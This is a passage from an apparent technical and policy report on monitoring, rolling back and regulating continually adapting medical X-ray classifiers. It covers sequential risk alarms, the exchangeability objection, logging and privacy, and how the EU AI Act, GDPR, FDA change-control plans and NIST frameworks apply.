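If each test pools all the labels collected so far, successive tests share data, so the risk of a false alarm grows more slowly. Even then, an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level gives at least one false alarm about 19% of the time over ten evenly spaced checks, and about 37% of the time over a hundred.

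Podkopaev and Ramdas addressed this problem in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021). Their test uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals built so that, with a chosen probability, every interval contains its true value. This lets the hospital check the result after every batch without raising the false-alarm rate. The test ignores shifts that do little harm to performance. It needs labels, though they can arrive late, and it was built for a fixed model.

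### An alarm that needs no new labels

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, extended the test to models that adapt without labels. They limit the running error rate, averaged over every version of the model used so far:

$$\bar R_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} R_k(p_k) \;\le\; R_0(p_0) + \epsilon$$

Here pₖ is the version of the model in use at step k, and R is its error rate on the data at that step. The right-hand side is the source model's error rate on the original kind of data plus a tolerated increase ε, which was five percentage points in most experiments.

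1. Before deployment, the software measures the source model's error rate on 1,000 labelled cases of the original kind. It adds an allowance for chance and the tolerance ε to set the alarm limit.
2. It gives each case an uncertainty score, one minus the highest class probability, and chooses the threshold that best separates wrong predictions from right ones. It "flags" any case above the threshold.
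3. After every update, it runs the new version on the same 1,000 cases and chooses the threshold again, because Tent lowers uncertainty in general.
4. It averages the share of test images flagged so far, and subtracts the share of original cases that the source model flagged but classified correctly. The result estimates the lowest error rate consistent with the flags.
5. It subtracts a further allowance for chance, taken from a confidence sequence, and raises the alarm if the remainder exceeds the limit.

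Suppose the source model flagged 12% of the original cases: 7% that it had misclassified and 5% that it had classified correctly. If the adapted model flags 30% of the hospital's X-rays, the estimated minimum error rate is 30% − 5% = 25%. The true error rate is the flagged share, minus the share flagged despite correct answers, plus the share with wrong answers that were not flagged. If 8% of the X-rays are flagged despite correct answers and 4% have wrong answers but are not flagged, the true rate is 26% and the minimum is valid. If those shares are 14% and 2%, the true rate is 18%, below the estimated minimum, and the hospital may get a false alarm.

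The method therefore assumes that, on average, the rate of correct but flagged test images is no higher than the rate of correct but flagged original cases plus the rate of wrong but unflagged test images. Checking this requires labels from the test stream. The assumption also protects only against false alarms. If a model is confidently wrong about 30% of X-rays and flags none of them, the assumption holds, but the estimated minimum error rate is below zero, so there is no alarm.

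When the assumption holds, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays within a limit that the operator chooses. Schirmer and colleagues set it at 20%. A hospital that wanted a separate alarm for each of five patient groups would have to split that 20% among the groups, leaving 4% for each, and every alarm would take longer to go off.

They tested four adaptation methods, Tent, CoTTA, SAR and SHOT. Under the heaviest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, the alarm went off in fewer than 800 images (25 batches of 32) for every method. It also detected the decline of a gender classifier trained on American school portraits from before 1970 and tested on later ones. It did not go off on ordinary photographs, or on satellite images where the error rate rose but stayed within the limit. When the team made Tent collapse by setting its learning rate too high, the alarm went off shortly afterwards.

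A simple alarm, tested for comparison, used the uncertainty score directly as the error. It missed the decline in three of four tests under gradually increasing noise, and it gave a false alarm for CoTTA on ordinary photographs. Re-choosing the threshold after each update makes confidence usable. Even so, the full method failed under severe noise when the adaptation method changed only the model's last layer. Replacing confidence with the distance between an image's features and those of the nearest class worked better in that case.

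A long period of good performance can delay the alarm, because the test limits the average error since the start. Suppose the limit is 15%, and the model has an error rate of 10% for 900 batches and 50% after that. Even if every X-ray is labelled, the running average passes 15% only after another 129 batches, or about 8,300 X-rays in batches of 64. The noisy ImageNet-C stream was bad from its first batch, so its short delay is little guide to how quickly the test would detect a late failure. The hospital can restart the average at each reset, as long as all the restarts share one false-alarm budget.

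The vendor also has to supply labelled original cases, which source-free adaptation was meant to avoid. Schirmer and colleagues report that 100 cases worked nearly as well as 1,000, though with a slight delay when the shift was gradual. A hospital should check this on its own data. Under the usual formula, the allowance for chance in the source error is about 4 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 14 with 100.

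### What a few labels add

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a small labelled sample with many unlabelled cases. A second model labels both sets, and the true labels correct its bias. Suppose the second model's labels imply that the deployed model's error rate is 12% on the unlabelled X-rays and 10% on the labelled ones, where the true rate is 18%. The corrected estimate is 12 + (18 − 10) = 20%. A poor second model makes this estimate noisier but does not bias it, so the false-alarm guarantee needs no assumption about that model's quality.

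In the image experiment, each step supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled images, and the noise in the images slowly increased from step to step. The true running error passed the limit at step 600.

| Monitor | Alarm |
|---|---|
| Labelled and unlabelled images | About step 760 |
| Labelled images only | About step 800 |
| Unlabelled images only (the method of Schirmer and colleagues) | None during the test |

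The method does only modestly better than labels alone, but much better than no labels. The monitored model was fixed, so the result doesn't show that the label-free alarm would have missed the same decline in an adapting model. Zhang and colleagues leave test-time adaptation to future work. Their correction should also work for an adapting model if the hospital samples cases at random and scores each one using the prediction of the model version that classified it.

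### The exchangeability objection

In *The Premise Is the Problem* (October 2026), Han, Li and colleagues challenged monitors that track the same errors that drive the updates. They studied models that forecast the next 96 values of a series, such as electricity use or traffic. A small adapter corrects each forecast and learns from the true values once they are known.

The monitor tracks a stake of imaginary money that starts at 1. It ranks each new error score among earlier scores, and the stake grows when the new score is unusually large. Under one of its betting rules, a score in the top 1% multiplies the stake by at least five, while the lowest possible score halves it. If the scores are exchangeable, meaning every order is equally probable, the probability that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. But if large scores tend to follow one another, two in a row can take the stake past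 20 without any lasting change in the data.

Han and colleagues found three ways in which that premise failed:

- Consecutive forecasts overlap. Two 96-step forecasts made one step apart share 95 of their 96 true values, so their errors are nearly the same. In a simulation with no harmful change, overlap alone raised the number of runs with an alarm from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59.
- The adapter's learning changes its own scores. In another simulation, alarms came in all 60 runs while the adapter was still learning how noisy the data were, and in one to three runs when the team held that estimate fixed. Waiting 2,000 steps before monitoring removed these alarms.
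- Real data are dependent before any adaptation. The frozen models' errors set off the alarm in all 45 runs on real series.

The textbook version of the monitor crossed its limit in all 180 runs on real series. With exchangeable scores, it would cross in at most nine of them on average. Real series can contain genuine changes, so these crossings, unlike those in the simulations, cannot all be counted as false alarms.

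Adaptation can also hide a real change. The team shifted the true values by a fixed amount partway through each series. Within 960 steps, a detector monitoring the frozen model's errors raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs, and in none of the 45 unshifted runs. The same detector raised no alarms when monitoring the adapted model's errors, because the adapter had absorbed the shift, as it is designed to. An operator who watched only the adapted model would therefore not learn that conditions had changed.

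On the weather series, a brief disturbance set off an alarm, and the response to it made the adapter's forecasts diverge on two of the three forecasting models. Part of that response was a sudden increase in the adapter's parameter uncertainty. Removing this increase cut the number of divergences across 450 runs from 60 to one.

The size of these errors does not carry over to an X-ray classifier, because each X-ray has its own diagnosis and the overlap behind the most extreme result is absent. The test by Schirmer and colleagues does not require exchangeability either, since it lets the data change over time and defines each version's error rate given the images used to update it. But it assumes that the test cases are independent. If every patient contributes four nearly identical images, 400 images provide about as much information as 100, and the allowance for chance should be about twice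 as wide.

The objection applies more directly to the method in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024), which Han and colleagues name as the design they question. The method uses a betting-based test to check whether the adapted classifier's entropies still follow the pattern they had on source data, and uses the same evidence to push them back towards that pattern. Because the updates change the same quantity that the monitor measures, a return to normal entropy need not mean a return to correct answers. Bar and colleagues report better accuracy under shift and no harm without it, but nobody has repeated the forecasting experiments on their classifiers. A hospital can test any monitor's premise by replaying stretches of its own stream where accuracy, checked against labels, was steady, and counting the alarms.

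### A monitoring procedure

The hospital should keep running the source model on the same X-rays as the adapted model, with its original batch normalisation statistics and no updates. The difference in accuracy depends only on the X-rays where the two models disagree, so radiologists can estimate it by reading only those cases. Suppose the models disagree on 600 of 10,000 X-rays. Radiologists read 100 of the 600, chosen at random, and find the adapted model right on 65 and the source model right on 35. The adapted model is then about 1.8 points more accurate overall, with a standard error of 0.6 points. Reading 100 X-rays chosen at random from all 10,000 would give a standard error of about 2.4 points.

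Disagreements between the models do not reveal errors that both make. To find those, the hospital also needs the random sample of labelled X-rays that it uses to measure gaps between groups, preferably with one image per patient.

A fixed set of probe cases with confirmed diagnoses shows how updates change the model's results for each patient group. The software should run these cases on a copy of the model with updates switched off, and never in a batch with live patients, because the probes would otherwise change the model and other people's results. Using the same cases each time makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the set includes 200 older patients, and a new version gets 16 of them wrong that the previous version got right, and four right that it got wrong. Accuracy for that group has fallen by six percentage points. If each of the 20 changes were equally likely to be for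 better or worse, at least 16 would be for the worse only about 0.6% of the time. Checking every version still requires a sequential test. Old probes also cannot represent a new scanner, so the hospital should add recent cases while keeping the original set for comparison.

| Component | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Source model in parallel | Updates that do worse than no adaptation | Errors both models make |
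| Random labelled sample | A rise in the actual error rate | Brief or rare failures |
| Probe cases by group | A version that treats known cases differently | Failures on new kinds of image |
| Label-free alarm | A widespread rise in uncertainty | Confident errors |

The log should record each update's version number, preceding version, time and settings, and the identifiers of the images used. It should also record which version made each prediction. A saved version has to include the parameters and everything else the method carries forward, such as running averages and stored features.

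Before deployment, the hospital should write down how much error may rise, the lowest acceptable accuracy for each group, how many false alarms it will accept and who may switch the updates off. It should also rehearse its response to an alarm on recorded data, given what happened on the weather series.

After an alarm, staff should first stop the updates, then choose which version to restore. The source model is not always the best choice. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) used a long stream of severe, changing corruptions on which a source ResNet-50 was right 1.3% of the time. With a vision transformer on the same stream, the adaptation method ROID had an error rate of 76.0% without resets and 84.0% with a rule that reset parameters when it detected collapse. The same rule lowered ROID's error in the other eight settings. The paper's own method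 relies less on the source model when that model's predictions are uncertain, but it cannot detect when the source model is confidently wrong.

Staff should therefore compare the source model, the latest version and a few stored ones on recent labelled X-rays. *Learn Faster and Remember More* (2025) merges several earlier versions to keep what the model learned under past conditions. Merging would be risky after a poisoning attack, because any version saved after the first hostile image may carry its effects. The hospital should restore a version saved before that image and block the source of the attack before resuming updates.

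### Labels, storage and privacy

Labelling is the main burden, and labelling only a small sample delays the alarm. In the image experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the alarm came 160 labelled images after the limit was crossed. A hospital that labels five of its 200 daily X-rays would need 32 days to collect that many, and the model would process 6,400 X-rays in that time. If radiologists take three days to return each reading, the model would process another 600 before the alarm.

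Saving old versions of a model takes little storage when few parameters adapt. For the vision transformer in the privacy experiments, each copy takes about 150 kilobytes, so 1,000 versions take about 150 megabytes. CoTTA updates every parameter, so 1,000 versions of a transformer with 86 million parameters would take about 340 gigabytes.

Saved versions also create a privacy risk, because an attacker can compare two consecutive ones to see the effect of a single update. DP-Tent's guarantee already accounts for this, but ordinary Tent has no such protection. The log increases the risk because it lists whose images went into each update. The hospital should store the log apart from the versions, restrict access to both, and delete old versions on a schedule that meets its legal logging duties. Keeping one version a day instead of one per batch exposes less about each patient, but a rollback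 may then lose up to a day of good updates.

### What rollback cannot repair

Restoring an earlier version changes only future answers. A patient whom the model wrongly cleared may already have gone home without antibiotics. The hospital can use the log to find all the X-rays that the faulty versions classified, run them again on the restored version, and send those with a different answer to a radiologist first. A radiologist should also read a sample of the others, since the restored version may make the same mistake.

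Like a reset, rollback does not change shared copies of the parameters or answers that outsiders have saved. Wrong diagnoses can also remain in patients' records. If the hospital later uses those records as labels, to choose a version or to retrain the model, the discarded version's errors will count as correct answers.

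## What laws and trustworthy-AI frameworks require of an updating model

A hospital must be able to show that it was allowed to let its X-ray classifier change, even if it can restore an earlier version. In the European Union, the Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Medical Device Regulation are binding. In the United States, a federal statute lets manufacturers agree on some changes to a medical device in advance with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Regulators and auditors also rely on FDA guidance, opinions of data protection authorities, technical standards and the frameworks of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), although these are not binding in themselves.

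The AI Act, the GDPR and the FDA's guidance do not mention test-time adaptation (TTA) by name. The AI Act comes closest, because its definition of an AI system, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3 Definitions*, covers systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and several of its provisions concern systems that continue to learn in use. Those provisions almost certainly apply to a model that never resets, but they may not apply to one that returns to its source parameters after every batch, because it keeps no updates from one batch to the next.

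### When the EU requirements start

Diagnostic software of this kind needs an independent assessment under the Medical Device Regulation, which makes it a high-risk system under the AI Act. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, set them to start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. It did not change the Act's wording on systems that continue to learn.

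Systems on the market before the start date are exempt from the requirements until their design changes significantly. If a vendor sells a frozen classifier in 2027 and switches on Tent in 2029, the classifier would probably lose this exemption, because learning during use is a new design feature. If the classifier adapted from the day of sale, the vendor could argue that each update changes the parameters but not the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

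The AI Act's requirements for medical devices may also shrink. By 2 August 2027 the European Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, and it can then limit the matching duties, including those on accuracy, logging and cybersecurity. The Medical Device Regulation applies before and after any such change.

### A planned change or a new system

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" counts as a new system and must pass a new conformity assessment (the check that it meets the Act's requirements). This applies even if the same hospital keeps using the system (myctrl.tools, *Article 43.4*). A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose.

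For systems that continue to learn, the Act makes an exception for changes to the system "and its performance" that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. Whether a method like Tent qualifies therefore depends on what counts as determining a change in advance. Tent's update rule is fixed before deployment, but the parameters it produces depend on data from patients seen afterward.

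CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) takes a permissive view of the rule on substantial modification. The series it belongs to had support or input from members of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, including Apple and Microsoft. The paper argues that performance changes from online learning can fall outside the rule if the provider anticipated and assessed them and they stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. The provider can choose wide limits to leave more room for updates, but then has to show that the system complies everywhere within them.

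Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) knew of no technique that would let a provider calculate, before release, how far a given amount of further training might change a model's behaviour, and they doubted that one would appear soon. They argue that with deep networks there is generally no guarantee that anyone can anticipate the effect of new data before seeing it. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, their study for the Commission's research centre, is about general-purpose models, but the argument applies equally to an image classifier that learns by gradient descent.

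The very simple model in the earlier two-group example shows what the permissive reading would require. Its only adaptable parameter was an offset, and the second update moved it to +0.228, where every diagnosis in group B was wrong. Suppose the vendor had programmed the software to keep the offset between −0.15 and +0.15. The vendor could then have calculated every possible outcome on its test patients before the sale. Anywhere in that range, the model is right for at least 67% of group A and all of group B, so neither group does worse than with the source model. A limit of 0.25 would have allowed the failure, but the same calculation would have revealed it.

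No such list of outcomes exists for a vision transformer with 38,400 adaptable parameters. Clipping limits how far the parameters can move. With a clipping limit of 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, plain gradient steps over 782 batches can move them a distance of at most 7.82. But limiting that distance does not by itself limit the model's errors, and Pacchiardi and colleagues find that the step from one to the other is missing. Even the offset calculation holds only for patients like those in the vendor's test set.

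The provider could instead specify in advance that an updated version goes into use only if it passes a stated test, for each patient group, on labelled local X-rays. The provider would not know which versions will arise, but it would know the minimum performance that any released version had shown. This seems the most defensible way to use the exception. Continual updates that go live unchecked are much harder to defend, because nothing then keeps performance at the level the provider assessed.

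CERRE reported in June 2026 that the European Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. The explanatory notes to the EU AI Act add some uncertainty. Recital 128 refers to a change that "may affect" compliance, which is a lower bar than the Act's binding definition, under which compliance "is affected".

CERRE suggests that the guidelines should treat a significant effect on bias or robustness as a sign of substantial modification. One of its test cases is a recruitment system that its user periodically retrains on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift its performance across demographic groups. An adapting X-ray model could raise the same question every week. If updates make it more accurate overall but less accurate for patients over 75, its average accuracy is not enough to determine whether it still complies.

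In another of CERRE's cases, a hospital feeds one system's risk score into the systems that advise on anaesthesia and monitor for deterioration after surgery. A routine, pre-declared update improves the score for elderly patients, but the other systems, though unchanged, were validated on the old scores and may now perform worse. With continual adaptation, the scores would shift after every batch. A hospital that passes an adapting model's output to other software would need to test the whole chain of systems at the limits of the permitted change.

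The rule also determines who is responsible. Tent needs only the source model and the incoming images, so a hospital's own engineers could add it to a frozen classifier they had bought. This would probably be a substantial modification, because the vendor never assessed it. Whoever makes a substantial modification becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. Under the 2026 amendments, the original vendor must then supply technical documentation, information about known failure modes and targeted access for testing, but does not have to carry out the new assessment.

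### Accuracy, feedback loops and attacks

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to "perform consistently" throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must state how accurate they are. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives a new X-ray machine as an example of the shifts that robustness covers. Vendors therefore have reason both to adapt a model to such shifts and to limit how much it changes.

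A vendor of a frozen model can declare the accuracy it measured, but for an adapting model that figure describes only one version. The vendor of an adapting model could instead declare the lowest accuracy that its release test allows, and support that figure with results from long streams of data in a realistic order. Published papers report such results only for benchmarks, and the long runs by Press and colleagues are not reassuring.

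For systems that continue to learn, developers must also "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence the input for later operations. In test-time adaptation (TTA), this can happen most directly through the parameters, because the model's own predictions determine the update. The purpose of the rule covers these predictions because the model learns from them, although a strict reader could object that the actual input, such as the next X-ray, is unaffected.

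The model's answers can also affect its later inputs by changing which patients the hospital scans again. Suppose 100 patients have one scan each, and the model flags 10 of them. If each of those 10 has two follow-up scans, they supply 30 of 120 images, or 25%, and pull the updates further towards "pneumonia". To address both problems, a provider would have to test for collapse and for lost accuracy by group on a stream that includes the follow-up scans. Papers on TTA often test for collapse but rarely for errors by group. The benchmark streams described earlier are fixed in advance, so they cannot show how the model's answers affect later images.

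The same article requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter a system's outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks. The text describes data poisoning as manipulation of the training data set. During use, Tent has no separate training set and learns from the images that users submit, so treating test-time poisoning as data poisoning is an inference, though a natural one. An outside clinic with a valid account is authorised to submit X-rays but not to change other patients' diagnoses, so on this reading its attack would count as one by an unauthorised third party.

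The 2026 amendments allow some products to meet the cybersecurity requirement by complying with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. That law excludes medical devices, so an X-ray classifier cannot meet the requirement this way. Evidence that it meets the requirement has to come from attack tests on the device as sold. Researchers have published suitable methods and many benchmark results for poisoning attacks, but apparently none for attacks on confidentiality.

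Checklists and standards can help organise this evidence, but they are voluntary. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* turns the requirements into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the developer has documented accuracy, error rates and limits, and whether the developer has completed robustness tests. For an adapting model, each "yes" should include a version number and a date. aai-institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* recommends monitoring, for example with anomaly detection, and refers developers to ISO/IEC TS 25058 and the ISO/IEC TR 24029 series for evaluating robustness.

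### Logs and monitoring

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically over their lifetime, including events that help to identify a substantial modification. Providers and hospitals must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act does not specify what an adapting model should log, but a list of X-rays and diagnoses without version numbers would hardly be enough. The duty covers records of events and does not appear to require copies of old parameters, so a hospital that wants to limit what a thief could learn may be able to delete those copies sooner.

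Providers must also monitor their systems after sale. According to Recital 155, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*, this monitoring is key to addressing risks from systems that continue to learn. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with an optional template.

This duty is harder to meet when each site adapts its own copy of the model. A vendor whose classifier adapts separately at 50 hospitals has 50 diverging models to monitor. If each runs the label-free alarm by Schirmer and colleagues with their 20% limit on false alarms, the vendor should expect up to ten false alarms even if nothing goes wrong. That alarm comes closest in the TTA literature to providing the evidence a monitoring plan needs, but it has not been tested in a hospital.

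### Using sensitive data to look for bias

The GDPR gives stricter protection to "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity and health. Article 4a of the AI Act, which the European Union added in 2026, allows the use of such data to detect and correct bias. The earlier version covered only providers of high-risk systems, but Article 4a also covers organisations that use these systems, such as hospitals. It already applies, before the high-risk requirements take effect. It permits hospitals to check for bias in this way but does not require them to.

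The processing must be "strictly necessary", a limit that the EU's data protection bodies had urged lawmakers to keep, according to the National Law Review. The hospital may process the data only if it cannot achieve the same purpose with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must pseudonymise the data, control and document access to them, and record why it needed them.

Two further conditions particularly affect an adapting model. The first is that other parties may not receive or access the sensitive data, so the hospital would have to calculate error rates by ethnicity itself and send the vendor only the totals, with groups large enough that nobody can identify a patient. The second is that the hospital must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Because a corrected bias can return with the next hundred batches,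 drawing a fresh sample for each audit and deleting it afterwards fits this condition better than keeping a permanent file of patients' ethnicity.

Methods that need every patient's ethnicity at prediction time, such as FairDomain's fairness module, are harder to justify. The provider would have to argue that correction never ends and that no less intrusive method works, and there are almost no published group comparisons to support that argument.

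### What data protection law adds

The GDPR applies now. The Commission has proposed changes to it, but Parliament and Council were still negotiating them in the summer of 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

The principle of purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect personal data for a specified purpose and not to use them later in a way incompatible with it. A hospital takes an X-ray to diagnose the patient, but Tent's update normally serves only later patients. This looks like a second purpose, so the hospital would need to show that it is compatible with the first or has its own legal basis. If the model adapts to a single image, makes its prediction and resets, the update serves that patient's diagnosis and the problem largely disappears. Both conclusions are inferences from the general rule.

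To decide whether a second purpose is compatible with the first, the hospital has to consider, among other things, how closely the purposes are linked, how sensitive the data are, what the consequences for patients might be and what safeguards exist. A continually adapting model shared with outside clinics would do badly on consequences and safeguards. The hospital should describe the updates in its data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for large-scale processing of health data. Papers on test-time adaptation do not discuss the purposes for which data are processed.

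Patients can ask for erasure in certain cases, for instance if they withdraw consent that the processing depended on. The right has exceptions, and a hospital may be legally required to keep the X-ray in the patient's record. That requirement probably doesn't extend to the X-ray's effect on a model. Whether the right to erasure covers that effect depends on whether the adapted parameters count as personal data.

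In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that authorities should decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if two probabilities are insignificant: that somebody could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model, and that somebody could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. The assessment must consider all the means that the operator or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The evidence can include how the developer selected and reduced the data, privacy techniques such as differential privacy, and tests against membership inference and reconstruction.

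The Board had models with a development phase in mind. An anonymity assessment of the source model covers the people in the original training data, but every later update adds data from people the assessment did not cover. For a continual model, the hospital would have to show that every version anyone can query or inspect is anonymous, even if someone compares one version with the next.

DP-Tent, by Li and colleagues, offers the strongest published evidence of this kind, because its guarantee covers the whole series of versions. It still would not settle the question, because the guarantee limits how successful any attack can be but does not rule attacks out, and the Board set no figure for "insignificant". The guarantee also covers only a single image, whereas the law protects a person who may have had a hundred images processed.

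The Board also noted that, if a developer has processed personal data unlawfully, authorities can order it to erase the data set or even the model. If the violation concerned only the updates, a hospital that has kept its source model could respond by discarding the adapted versions. The opinion does not cover health data or the compatibility of purposes, the two issues on which a hospital most needs guidance.

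### Change control plans for US medical devices

In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device usually needs a new FDA submission. Since the end of 2022, federal law has made an exception for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. The FDA's guidance on such plans for AI, finalised in December 2024, recommends that they contain three parts:

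- The **description of modifications** lists a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate. It states whether they happen automatically or manually, and whether they are the same for every device or differ between sites.
- The **modification protocol** sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against acceptance criteria and release it.
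- The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including bias, and the effect of all the changes together.

The guidance thus allows for automatic updates and for models that differ between hospitals. Adapting a classifier to another scanner that produces the same kind of image is also the kind of change it is meant to cover. The protocol is the difficult part. A hospital that takes 200 X-rays a day and updates on batches of 64 would create about 1,140 versions a year. Tent updates the model without labels and uses each new version immediately, so no acceptance test takes place before the next patient.

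A manufacturer could defend per-batch updates by submitting the source model and update rule as one product, testing them together on many streams, and presenting the later parameters as part of normal operation. This argument is good if the model resets after every batch, because the same batch always gives the same answers and testers can examine the device much like other software. It is weak if the model never resets, because the FDA would be reviewing every model that some future sequence of patients might produce, and the known failures on long streams show that some of these can be very bad.

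A slower arrangement would fit the three parts. The software would update a copy of the model that isn't used for patient care. Once a week, the manufacturer would test that copy on labelled X-rays kept out of the updates, check the results for each patient group, and release the copy only if it passed. The plan would specify which parameters can change, the largest permitted change, and which version to restore after a failure.

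Even this protocol can approve an inadequate model if enough candidates are tested. Suppose a version must detect at least 270 of 300 pneumonia cases, a sensitivity of 90%. A candidate whose true sensitivity is only 87% has about a 7% chance of passing. If a new candidate of that quality is tested on 300 fresh cases each week, one will almost certainly pass within a year. The protocol therefore needs a stricter threshold or a limit on attempts, set in advance. It also makes TTA less attractive, since the model adapts in days instead of minutes and still needs labels.

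In 2023 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts agreed on guiding principles under which such plans should be "focused and bounded". European and US regulators thus ask for much the same evidence, namely stated limits and results showing that the device remains safe within them. The TTA papers discussed here report how a method performed on particular benchmarks, but none sets an acceptance criterion and shows that every released version met it.

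### NIST's voluntary frameworks

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (version 1.0, January 2023) organises risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It recommends monitoring systems in production, documenting evaluations of their security, privacy and fairness, and having a working way to switch off a system that no longer behaves as intended. It sets no thresholds and offers no certification. An organisation that follows it with an adapting model would have to repeat the evaluations as the model changes and decide in advance how often to do so.

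The March 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning classifies attacks by the stage of learning at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It places poisoning in the training stage and evasion, in which an altered input fools a finished model, in the deployment stage. A test-time poisoning attacker has the access associated with deployment, which is control over some inputs and perhaps the ability to query the model, but achieves the effect associated with training. An auditor who tests a deployed classifier only for deployment-stage attacks would miss this threat to other patients.

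The taxonomy's goals transfer more easily. The attacks by Su and colleagues, which raise everyone's error rate, target availability. Attacks on a chosen patient or marker target integrity, and membership inference targets privacy. A security report organised by these goals would show that TTA research has covered availability and integrity on benchmarks, but not privacy.

### Requirements and evidence

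The table lists the main requirements and recommendations, what an adapting X-ray classifier would have to provide, and how far published TTA research provides it. How each one applies to TTA is an inference.

| Requirement | Status | Evidence needed | Available in TTA papers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes determined in advance (AI Act) | Binding, applies to medical devices with the 2028 requirements | Written limits on updates, and results by patient group at those limits | No |
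| Consistent, declared accuracy (AI Act) | Binding from August 2028 | Lowest accuracy over long streams in realistic order | Partly, on benchmarks |
| Control of feedback loops (AI Act) | Binding from August 2028 | Tests for collapse and group errors, with the model's answers affecting later images | Collapse only |
| Resistance to poisoning (AI Act) | Binding from August 2028 | Attacks on the complete system, counted on other patients' results | Partly, on benchmarks |
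| Resistance to confidentiality attacks (AI Act) | Binding from August 2028 | Membership and reconstruction tests across versions | No attacks; one formal guarantee |
| Logging (AI Act) | Binding from August 2028 | The version behind each prediction and the origin of each version | Not addressed |
| Monitoring after sale (AI Act) | Binding for high-risk systems; template voluntary | Alarms with a known error rate, and labelled samples | Partly |
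| Sensitive data for bias checks (AI Act) | Permission, in force since July 2026 | Proof of necessity, safeguards and deletion | Not addressed |
| Purpose limitation and erasure (GDPR) | Binding now | A legal basis for updating, and a way to remove a patient's influence | Resets only |
| Anonymity of the model (Opinion 28/2024) | Guidance on binding law | Proof that extraction is very improbable for every accessible version | Partly, per image |
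| Change control plan (FDA) | Optional route under binding law; details in guidance | An acceptance test passed by each version before release | No |
| Risk management and attack taxonomy (NIST) | Voluntary | Repeated, documented tests of security, privacy and fairness | Mostly security |

Nearly every row concerns the device as sold, with its own batch size, reset schedule and users, so citing better papers cannot fill the gaps. The vendor has to produce evidence on that system, or the hospital does if it added the updates itself.
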